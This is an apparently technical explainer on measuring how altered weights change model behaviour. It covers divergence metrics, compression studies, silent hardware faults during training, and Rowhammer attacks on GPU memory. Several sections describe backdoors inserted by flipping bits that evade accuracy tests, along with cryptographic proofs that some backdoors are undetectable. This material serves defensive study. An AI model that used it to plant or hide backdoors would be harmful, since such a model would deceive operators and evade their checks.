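The most direct measure is the share of changed answers. It requires both models' answers to the same questions but no answer key. It misses any change that leaves the top answer in place, so researchers also compare the probabilities behind the answers. Write pᵢ for the probability that the intact model gives to option i, and qᵢ for the altered model's. Two common measures are

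total variation = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

KL divergence = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Both are zero when the models agree exactly. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, giving most weight to the options that the intact model favours. Here are two invented questions:

| | A | B | C | D | Total variation | KL divergence |
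|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, intact | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | |
| Question 1, altered | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Question 2, intact | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| Question 2, altered | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The answer to the first question changes from A to B after only a small shift in probability. The answer to the second stays A, even though the shift is five times as large.

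Averaged over many tokens, total variation is close to the share of positions where the most probable next token changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 altered copies of 19 language models by quantization, pruning, layer removal, random noise and other means. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their most probable next token at every position. The share of positions where it changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that the most probable token changes at roughly 4% of positions.

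KL divergence is harder to interpret, because for small changes it grows with the square of the shift in probabilities. Models trained to tolerate quantization had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of models quantized after ordinary training, but changed 55% to 77% as many tokens. Felicio also compared copies across different models and texts. KL divergence was lower for the copy that had changed more tokens in 11% of the pairs, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1%.

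Average accuracy over a whole test can hide a serious loss of accuracy on a small part of it. If 200 of 10,000 questions are in a less common language and accuracy on them drops from 60% to 30%, total accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. The same problem affects any rare but important kind of request, such as dangerous requests that a model should refuse. Measuring accuracy separately for each subgroup reveals such a loss, but only if someone has thought of the subgroup beforehand.

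Damage can also affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a model by subtracting one calibration error from the other within a chosen subgroup. This difference can be zero even when the two versions are miscalibrated in opposite directions. If the intact model is 80% confident, the altered one is 70% confident, and both are right 75% of the time, the intact model is overconfident and the altered one is underconfident, but both have an error of five percentage points.

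### The photographs that pruned classifiers lose

In an early study of subgroups, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times from scratch at each of several levels of pruning. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training so that the remaining weights could adapt. They also quantized some models after training.

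Hooker and colleagues tested whether accuracy in each of the 1,000 categories had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also flagged any of the 50,000 test photographs for which the most common answer among the 30 compressed models differed from that among the 30 intact ones.

| Compression | Accuracy | Categories affected | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
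| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored as 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights and signals stored as 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but affected 170 categories. Some of them did better than the average category, but those that did worse lost far more on average than the others gained, so a few categories accounted for most of the damage from compression.

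Both counts probably include cases that neither pruning nor 16-bit storage caused. The researchers accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each category, so about 50 of the 1,000 would show up by chance. The 58 categories for 16-bit storage and the 68 for light pruning are barely above that, while 637 is far above it. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers hardly alters them, yet the researchers flagged more photographs for it than for removing 30% of the weights. Roughly 2,000 photographs probably had an unstable most common answer to begin with, so only the higher counts at 70% and 90% are clear evidence that pruning had an effect.

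The flagged photographs were difficult, and some had no single right answer. An intact model correctly classified only 39.8% of those flagged at 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 photographs without knowing which were flagged. Of the flagged photographs, 59% showed several objects that could each have justified a label, compared with 40% of the others. About 44% of the flagged photographs required a choice between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others.

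Removing weights can reduce accuracy much more on degraded photographs than on clean ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 5% of its original value. On photographs with impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels over the picture, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. On photographs with altered brightness, the relative loss was 8%. (The study's text attributes the 40% loss to another type of noise, for which its table gives 30%.) An operator who tests only on clean photographs would miss most of this damage.

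In a classifier with only ten categories, removing 90% of the weights significantly affected two categories, and removing 70% affected none. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the model still had enough weights for such a simple task.

### Changed answers in quantized language models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) did the corresponding experiment on language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and to Yi chat models with 6 and 34 billion, and tested them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original. In their main comparison, it differed by at most about two points, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which stores weights in 8 bits and leaves the internal signals at 16 bits, caused almost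 no switches.

These figures exclude answers that changed from one wrong option to another. Counting them would raise the total by 19% to 43%, depending on the test.

The next table gives the share of originally right and originally wrong MMLU answers that changed under two versions of one widely used quantization scheme.

| Model | 8-bit: right answers changed | 8-bit: wrong answers changed | 4-bit: right answers changed | 4-bit: wrong answers changed |
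|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.7% | 7.9% | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.2% | 7.7% | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.0% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi-6B | 2.8% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi-34B | 1.6% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Larger models usually changed less. The number of bits did not reliably predict how much a model changed, since a different 8-bit scheme changed 36% of Yi-34B's right answers, far more than any 4-bit scheme did.

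Gains nearly cancel losses mainly because wrong answers change far more often than right ones, as the table shows. This happens even though, on a question with four options, a right answer can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. If the 4-bit Llama-2-70B starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, then at the rates in the table it loses 5.0% of them, or 30. Of its 400 wrong answers, 13.2% change, or 53. If a third of those become right, it gains 18, and if half do, it gains 26. Accuracy therefore falls by between 0.4 and 1.2 points, while 48 to 56 answers switch between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues say that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

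The same cancellation can occur in perplexity. Some tokens of a text become less probable and others more so, and the average barely moves.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated two of the pruning experiments described earlier, Wanda and the removal of late layers, on Llama-2-13B. MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first, but the share of switched answers rose steadily from the start, and almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Flat accuracy therefore doesn't show that the removed layers had no effect.

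Answers changed more often on harder tasks. Two versions of one scheme changed 12% to 30% of the answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 2% to 4% on general trivia.

### Effects on free text

To see what a user would notice, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 out of 10 in its original form and between 6.80 and 7.23 under the six schemes. Scores fell more in the second turn, by up to 10%.

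These grades are noisy. One scheme appeared to improve Llama-2-13B by 0.35 points, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to the grader. An error that large could also explain a good part of the 70B model's loss. Stronger evidence of a loss is that all six schemes lowered the score of Llama-2-70B, and all five tested on Yi-34B lowered its score.

Dutta and colleagues also read the models' replies. When asked to begin every sentence with the letter A, the 4-bit Llama-2-70B wrote loose sentences and capitalised the second word of each. When asked for books published after 1980, it included one from 1954. It converted a rating of 8.2 to a B but 8.0 to a B+. Yet its MMLU accuracy was within a point of the original's. The researchers chose these examples from about 30 similar ones and call the exercise subjective. In one of their ten examples, the 4-bit model was right and the 8-bit model was wrong.

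### Newer measurements

Rababah and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at 2 to 8 bits per weight. Their most prominent number, a "decision flip rate" of 31.8%, is too high because it includes questions that both the original model and the compressed one got wrong. It comes from a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on school science questions. The original answered 80.8% correctly, the 6-bit version 71.0%, and both were right on 68.2%. This means 12.6% of the answers turned wrong and 2.8% turned right, so 15.4% switched between right and wrong.

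Even that figure may not measure the effect of quantization. Mistral-7B lost ten points at 8 bits, the mildest step, and then almost nothing more down to 4 bits. Its perplexity jumped from 5.54 to 6.98 at 8 bits and was only 7.06 in one of the 4-bit versions. Damage from rounding should grow as the rounding gets coarser, so this pattern suggests that the researchers tested the intact and quantized models under different conditions.

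A better-controlled study asks whether a changed answer is a loss at all. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a model specialised in programming. They split the answers that switched into gains and losses:

new score = old score + (gains − losses) / number of questions

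Across all versions, those with a larger KL divergence tended to score lower (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. KL divergence in this group still correlated with the number of switched answers (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but it did not show whether the switches were gains or losses.

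Nikolić and colleagues chose the boundary of this group so that the correlation inside it would be insignificant, which makes their main result partly circular. They got much the same result when they instead included every version that kept 99% of the original score. But when scores are nearly equal, there is little variation for any measure to predict. Each group also had 16 to 22 models, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. All four researchers work at ByteShape, a company whose quantized model appears in one of the tests.

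That test used programming problems that only one of two quantized versions solved. For each problem, the researchers picked the version whose output distribution was closer to the original model's. That version was the successful one only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Many different programs can meet the same specification, so a program that differs from the original's need not be wrong.

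The direction of a change matters less, though, to someone looking for a fault. An operator who intended no change wants to know about 50 gains as well as 50 losses, because either is evidence that the weights or the software have changed.

None of these four studies of language models measured refusals of dangerous requests or accuracy in less common languages. Felicio did include questions machine-translated into Portuguese, and the number of changed tokens for a given KL divergence was about the same as in English. However, this doesn't show whether quantization reduces accuracy more in one language than in another. The overall scores can't show this either, because a small subgroup barely affects them.

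### Were the changed answers near-ties?

A defender of compressed models can argue that most of the changed answers were almost arbitrary to begin with. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.40 and answer B 0.39, a tiny disturbance can reverse its choice.

For small disturbances, simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the first choice leads the second by a margin δ. For any other option to overtake it, the probability that the leader loses and the probability that the challenger gains must together be at least δ. Neither can exceed the total variation, so

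total variation ≥ δ / 2

If the total variation on a question is 0.04, the answer can change only where the top token's lead over the second was 0.08 or less. Felicio checked this limit at 2.76 million changed tokens and found no exception. Models that compute in bfloat16 round their scores so coarsely that the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.2% of positions. These ties accounted for most of the changes under the lightest alterations.

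Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's answers on MMLU changed most often where its top option had only a small lead over the second. The lead averaged 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, which also explains why wrong answers are less stable. In the data of Rababah and colleagues, Vicuna-7B scored 52% on a test of pronouns both before and after 6-bit quantization, while 45% of its answers switched between right and wrong. This is close to what guessing would produce, because each question has two options, and two sets of random guesses would each score about 50% and differ on about half the questions.

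*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests small models on the same questions at two levels of precision and treats disagreement as a warning that the answer is wrong. The best warning of this kind was only 0.001 better than entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, with a margin of error from −0.009 to +0.011. Disagreement therefore added almost nothing to what the model's own uncertainty already indicated, as one would expect if the answers that changed were mostly ones on which the model was nearly undecided.

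But the inequality applies to each question separately, so an average total variation can mislead. An average of 0.04 could mean 0.04 on every token, or 0.80 on one token in twenty and zero on the rest. In the second case, the model's top choice could change on the affected tokens even if it originally had a probability of 1.0. Felicio found that on GSM8K most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

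The clearest evidence against the reply comes from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Felicio pruned it in two ways that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8 points. If all changed tokens were interchangeable near-ties, the two methods should have had similar effects on accuracy. The comparison covers only one model and one task, but a gap of 38 points is too large to dismiss.

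Near-ties also matter more in long answers than in multiple-choice tests, because a different choice of one token can lead to a different solution. The change may be harmless, as when two wordings lead to the same result, or it may start a wrong calculation.

Near-ties probably explain most changed answers after mild quantization, and a smaller share as the damage grows. An operator who has the intact model's probabilities can distinguish mild from more serious damage by sorting the changed answers by how far each original answer led the runner-up. If only answers with small leads changed, that is consistent with a slight disturbance such as rounding. If answers that the original model gave with a probability of 0.95 also changed, the disturbance was larger.

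### Deliberate changes that leave accuracy alone

All these measures depend on what the test contains. A backdoor takes effect only when the input contains its trigger, and an ordinary test set contains no triggers. A model with a backdoor can therefore answer every test question as before, so accuracy, changed answers and divergence all look normal. An attacker can add a backdoor by changing weights after training, without touching the training data.

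*ROBBIN* (2026) reports backdoors that were inserted by flipping bits in a running model's memory and worked about 90% of the time on three hardware devices. Ordinary accuracy afterwards was close to 85% in models with 32-bit weights. Whether an operator would notice depends on the model's accuracy before the change. An ordinary test would probably miss a drop from 86% but would catch a drop from 95%. The study also compares an earlier method whose results varied widely between devices. With that method, unintended flips sometimes landed in sign or exponent bits and reduced accuracy, so an accuracy test could have revealed the tampering.

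An attacker can also change the model's answer to one particular input without using a trigger. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports that flipping an average of about seven bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet made it mislabel the chosen photograph in every trial. Accuracy on other inputs fell by 0.09%, or fewer than 50 photographs in a test set of 50,000. Few operators would investigate such a small drop, and comparing the model's answers with the original's would expose the target only if the test included that photograph.

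In the compression studies, the answers that changed tended to be ones the intact model was unsure about, because the compression didn't target any particular question. Here someone has chosen which answer to change, so it can change even if the intact model was confident in it.

### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no practical test can solve this problem. They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. The trainer is dishonest, and the customer wants to know whether the finished model they receive contains a backdoor.

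The proofs make the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved this, but much of the internet's security depends on similar assumptions. "Undetectable" therefore means that no efficient procedure can detect the backdoor. A search through every possible input might still find it, but would take too long to be practical.

The first result applies to any classifier when the customer has only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. It uses digital signatures, which are easy to verify but infeasible to forge without a secret key. This makes it infeasible for anyone without the trainer's key to find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by querying both. Testing the model on more inputs therefore doesn't help the customer.

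The second result is stronger but narrower. It holds even if the customer has white-box access, meaning they can see the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. However, the proof covers only specific algorithms that learn from random features. These algorithms draw one set of weights at random, keep it fixed, and train only the weights that combine the resulting features. The proof does not cover image classifiers or language models trained throughout by backpropagation. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

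A proof that a backdoor can't be detected also doesn't rule out removing it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a later paper by Goldwasser and others, presented at a 2025 conference, on removing backdoors without detecting them first. Overwriting the low-order bits of every model, the precaution described earlier, follows the same general idea.

An operator who has a copy of the model from before the tampering can find every changed weight by comparing the two copies bit by bit, without having to recognise a backdoor or guess its trigger. The cryptographic results do not protect the attacker from this comparison, because they concern whether a given model is clean, not whether two lists of numbers are equal. However, if the dishonest trainer supplied the reference copy, the backdoor is in both copies, and a perfect match shows only that nobody has altered the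 model since delivery.

In the white-box result, the dishonest trainer controls only the random numbers used in training. An operator could remove that control by training the model again with random numbers that the trainer did not choose.

The comparison must also cover the weights loaded in memory, which can contain flipped bits even when the file on disk matches the reference copy. A customer who reaches a model only through a provider's service cannot read its weights. They can compare its outputs with those of a clean copy, which may reveal accidental damage or a substituted model, but the black-box result means this cannot rule out a well-made backdoor.

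## Hardware faults during training and in memory

In most of the experiments so far, researchers damaged the weights on purpose. Faulty hardware can also damage them. A processor may miscalculate during training, so that the finished weights differ from those a working machine would have produced. A memory chip may flip a bit in a model already in use. Both faults are rare on any one machine, but training a large language model uses thousands of machines for weeks or months.

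### How often processors miscalculate

In 2021, engineers at Meta and Google reported silent data corruption (wrong results without any error signal) in their companies' fleets of ordinary processors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the cause as defects in individual devices that produce errors only under certain loads or temperatures.

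The team behind Google's Gemini models estimated in 2023 that silent corruption affected its very large training runs every week or two. Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, the type of processor that runs most large models. That is one interruption every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

More recently, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a detector that repeats suspicious calculations and compares the results, described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. In 35 million GPU-hours of training, it confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to the figures from Google and Meta.

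The three companies did not count the same thing, though. All six of Meta's incidents were interruptions, but only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure, so Meta's true number was probably higher. ByteDance's count may also be slightly low, because the detector checked only a sample of some calculations, and other tests found one more faulty GPU.

There seems to be no comparable public count for inference, which means running finished models. If inference GPUs failed at ByteDance's rate, a service with 1,000 of them would have an incident about every 80 days. The real rate could be quite different, since training keeps GPUs under heavy load for long periods. Errors during inference are also harder to count, because a service normally calculates each answer only once and has nothing to compare it with.

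### Faulty processors that pass their tests

Lei and colleagues repeated a small training run 50 times on one faulty GPU, with identical settings, and only one run differed from the others. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, which they repeated about 920,000 times. The correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

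A standard test can easily miss a fault like this. The GPU vendor's diagnostics take hours, yet they identified only two of eight faulty machines. Lei and colleagues point out that these machines had already passed strict testing before entering service, so the sample consisted of faults that tests tend to miss. An earlier study put the detection rate of such tests at about 70%. Restarting a machine can also hide a fault for a while. One GPU passed every test after a reboot but produced errors again a month later.

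A GPU that passes its tests when new can also develop a fault later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Testing before deployment revealed only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. The vendor's analysis suggests that long periods of intense calculation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits.

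Temperature, clock speed and hardware error counters looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. Engineers therefore tend to notice a fault through its effects on training, and they usually suspect the software first. In one training run at ByteDance, the loss suddenly spiked. Engineers restarted the run from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. The loss spiked again in the second run but was normal in the third and fourth. It then spiked in four of the next five runs, at different steps from before. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers took the machines out of service and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

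Monitoring a calculation more closely can reduce the errors. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the recording changed the timing of the calculations. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on a faulty machine, which rarely made errors when they compared every part of the calculation but made them at every step when they compared less often.

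### From one wrong product to the weights

The effect of a wrong product depends on when it occurs. An error in the forward pass, when examples run through the layers, corrupts some of the signals between them. The computer discards those signals after the step, so they affect the weights only through the gradient, the list of slopes used to update the weights. An error in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient by backpropagation, can corrupt the gradient directly.

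In a large training run, many machines calculate gradients from different examples and average them. If one machine in 1,000 calculates its gradient wrongly, averaging divides the error by 1,000. But if the faulty gradient contains an infinite value, the average is infinite too, so one machine can ruin the training step for all of them.

An algorithm called the optimizer then turns the gradient into a change to each weight. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of g². With typical settings, and leaving out some small terms, each step computes

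m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × (old v) + 0.001 × g²

change in weight = −η × m / √v

where η, the learning rate, sets the overall size of the steps. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time. Then m is 0.01, √v is also 0.01, and the weight moves by η per step. Now a fault produces a gradient of 1 for a single step. This raises m to 0.109 and √v to 0.033, so the weight moves by 3.3η. Even a gradient of a million would not move it further, because m and √v grow together.

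The aftereffects last longer. If the gradient returns to 0.01, the weight still moves too fast for about 14 steps, because m still reflects the wrong value. Then it moves too slowly, because the error takes much longer to fade from v than from m. After 50 steps the weight moves at a third of its normal speed, and after 1,000 steps it still moves at less than half.

A far larger error can make g² so large that v becomes infinite. From then on, m/√v is zero and the weight stops learning. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, saw training stall in this way when they turned off gradient clipping, a common safeguard. Clipping limits the gradient's length ‖g‖ to a threshold τ by multiplying every entry by τ/‖g‖ when ‖g‖ is greater than τ.

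Clipping prevents the worst damage, but it also shrinks the gradient's healthy entries. If a fault raises the gradient's length to a million and τ is 1, those entries shrink by a factor of a million, and the model learns almost nothing from that step's examples. If the length is infinite, every entry becomes zero, and the weights move only in the direction stored in m from earlier steps.

### Why the loss recovers and the weights do not

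Training recomputes the loss at every step. If a bad update raises the loss, later gradient steps usually bring it back down. However, many different settings of the weights give nearly the same loss, so training may not return to the weights it would have reached without the bad update.

Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They removed all other sources of randomness, so any difference had to come from a fault. The training loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. On one faulty machine, the weights matched perfectly until the first error occurred at step 450, and then quickly diverged.

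The weights drifted at similar speeds on most of the machines, although some made errors far more often than others. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one part of the forward pass were wrong, compared with fewer than one in a trillion on another. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors mainly start the drift, and that once two copies of a model differ slightly, training itself drives them further apart.

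Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, most of the faulty machines that made any difference changed about 5% of the model's answers. Reordering the training examples on a healthy machine changed 6.7%. Accuracy was also about the same in most cases, so these faults did no more harm than the arbitrary choice of what order to put the examples in.

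The exception was one machine whose model scored 0% on CosmosQA, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. Its loss had spiked near the end of training. The loss also spiked on two other faulty machines, but in the middle of training, which left time to recover. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also finds, on real faulty hardware, that the harm depends strongly on how stable training is when the corruption occurs.

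A reference copy can't reveal faults that occurred during training, because the weights were already wrong when training finished. To detect these faults, an operator would have to repeat the calculations on healthy hardware and compare the results, which works only if fault-free runs match exactly. In ordinary training they don't, because the order in which processors add numbers varies from run to run and changes the rounding. Zheng and colleagues report that fixing the order slowed ByteDance's training by less than 0.01%.

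### Which faults do lasting harm

Real faults are too rare and irregular for controlled experiments, so Altenbernd and colleagues simulated them. They trained small language models on a single GPU and flipped bits in the numbers entering its matrix multiplications. Each group of 32 bits held two bfloat16 numbers. In a model with 60 million parameters, 22 of the 32 bit positions had no measurable effect on the loss after 1,000 steps. Four raised the loss, and six made the final test return "not a number", the code for an undefined result. All ten harmful positions were among the upper exponent bits, as expected from floating-point arithmetic.

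Errors in the backward pass did almost all of the measurable harm. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some of these errors raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Errors in the forward pass occasionally made the loss jump, but it fell back at once. Even the runs with no measurable harm ended with slightly different weights from the run without faults.

The frequency of the errors mattered a great deal. Using a particularly harmful type of error, Altenbernd and colleagues measured these losses after 1,000 steps:

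| Steps with an error | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A single error of this kind therefore left no measurable trace in the loss, but a GPU that makes the same error repeatedly is much more dangerous. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues reproduced every confirmed incident on the GPU where it had occurred, so repeated errors are the realistic case.

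The size of the initial jump in the loss poorly predicts the lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into different parts of two small language models during the forward pass. In the attention step, the model compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from each earlier token to decide how much information to take from that earlier token. Errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps that faded.

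Xia and colleagues' explanation is that attention weights must add up to a fixed total, which keeps the output at a normal size even when a query is badly wrong. The output then draws on the wrong tokens, and the error carries into the gradient. This is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The researchers damaged 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps, so the results can be used to compare the sensitivity of different parts, but not to predict how much harm a real fault would do.

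### Recomputing a bad step

If an operator notices an error before the next step begins, the remedy is simple: discard the step and calculate it again. Altenbernd and colleagues developed a detector for this purpose. It records the typical size of the weight changes in each step and raises an alarm when that size jumps, especially if the gradient has also grown. They tested it on three models trained for 10,000 steps, with a harmful fault about once every 100 steps that lasted between one and five steps. Converted from loss to perplexity, the results were:

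| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with bad steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 33.1 | 37.0 | 33.1 |
| 350 million | 25.8 | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 26.0 | 28.2 | 26.0 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector added about 1% to the training time. It succeeded partly because the researchers chose faults that cause obvious jumps and switched them off during every recomputation. A defective GPU could repeat its error during recomputation, although most of the defective GPUs at ByteDance miscalculated only some of the time.

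Xia and colleagues tested the same detector on fainter damage. They trained two models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, for about 800 steps and damaged either 10 or 100,000 values in nearly every step. The table shows how much perplexity rose compared with training without faults:

| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Qwen, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
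| None | 4.04 | 5.43 | training failed | training failed |
| Alarm when the loss jumps | 4.03 | 5.24 | 27.6 | 36.3 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 2.49 | 3.24 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| TrainSDC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Altenbernd and colleagues' loss-based detector was practically useless against the fainter damage. It left more harm behind when 10 values were wrong than when 100,000 were, presumably because the heavier damage triggered it more often.

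Xia and colleagues propose TrainSDC, which calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. It also checks whether signals grow much more on one machine than on the others. When 10 values were damaged, these two checks detected only 43% of the forward errors in Llama and 41% in Qwen. Most of the protection came from a third measure, which makes errors in the backward pass less harmful without detecting them.

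This measure multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the stored exponent 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from 0 to 1 makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and its exponent is 01111010. The fourth bit is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which removes only one small contribution. On its own, scaling reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07 in Llama and from 5.43 to 0.25 in Qwen. It does not help with the top exponent bit, which is still 0, and it did not by itself prevent infinite gradients when 100,000 values were damaged.

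The whole method added 1.7% to the training time of Llama and 6.8% to that of Qwen. Xia and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves, on short training runs of small models, so independent tests on larger ones would be valuable. (A later section describes checksums on matrix products, another way to detect wrong calculations.)

### What error-correcting memory can repair

Weights can still be corrupted in memory after training. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each small block of data, called a word. The most common kind repairs one flipped bit per word and reports two, but it can handle three incorrectly.

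Error-correcting memory can miss an error, and even add to it, when three bits flip. For example, a simple code could store 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. If the memory contains 0001, the most likely cause is one flip from 0000, so the hardware restores 0000. If it contains 0011, both valid words are two flips away, so the hardware can only report an error. But if three bits of 0000 flip and leave 0111, the nearest valid word is 1111, so the hardware changes the word to 1111 and reports no error. Real codes need far fewer extra bits for each bit of data, but their valid words are also at least four flips apart, so three flips can cause the same mistake.

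On the Nvidia workstation cards discussed below, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the cards by up to 10%. The researchers who tested these cards assume that a protected word holds 16 bytes of data, enough for eight bfloat16 weights.

ECC works very well against isolated random flips. If every bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping, a model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 flipped bits on average, but only about one copy in 120,000 has two in the same word. ECC would fail often only at extreme error rates, such as those in the OPT-125M trials, or when flips cluster because of a failing chip or an attack.

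ECC protects stored data but not calculations, so it cannot detect a multiplication that gives the wrong result. It may also fail to repair stored data. Lei and colleagues traced one of ByteDance's incidents to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory, which ECC should have repaired but did not. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, rule out memory as the source of the silent corruption they studied. The two groups examined overlapping kinds of incidents at the same company, so memory is probably a rare source of silent errors there.

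### GPUHammer and GPUThor

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips that can allow one program to flip bits in another program's data. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer (2025)* was the first to demonstrate it on Nvidia GPUs, using cards with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. They were rare, at about 16 per gigabyte, but a single flip in the top exponent bit can ruin a model. ECC stopped the attack because it repairs isolated flips.

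Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips on four workstation cards, and enough of them fell close together to defeat ECC. They first tested part of each card's memory with ECC turned off:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Across the four cards, 387 words had two flipped bits, which ECC could have reported but not corrected. Two words had three flipped bits, which ECC might have miscorrected. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

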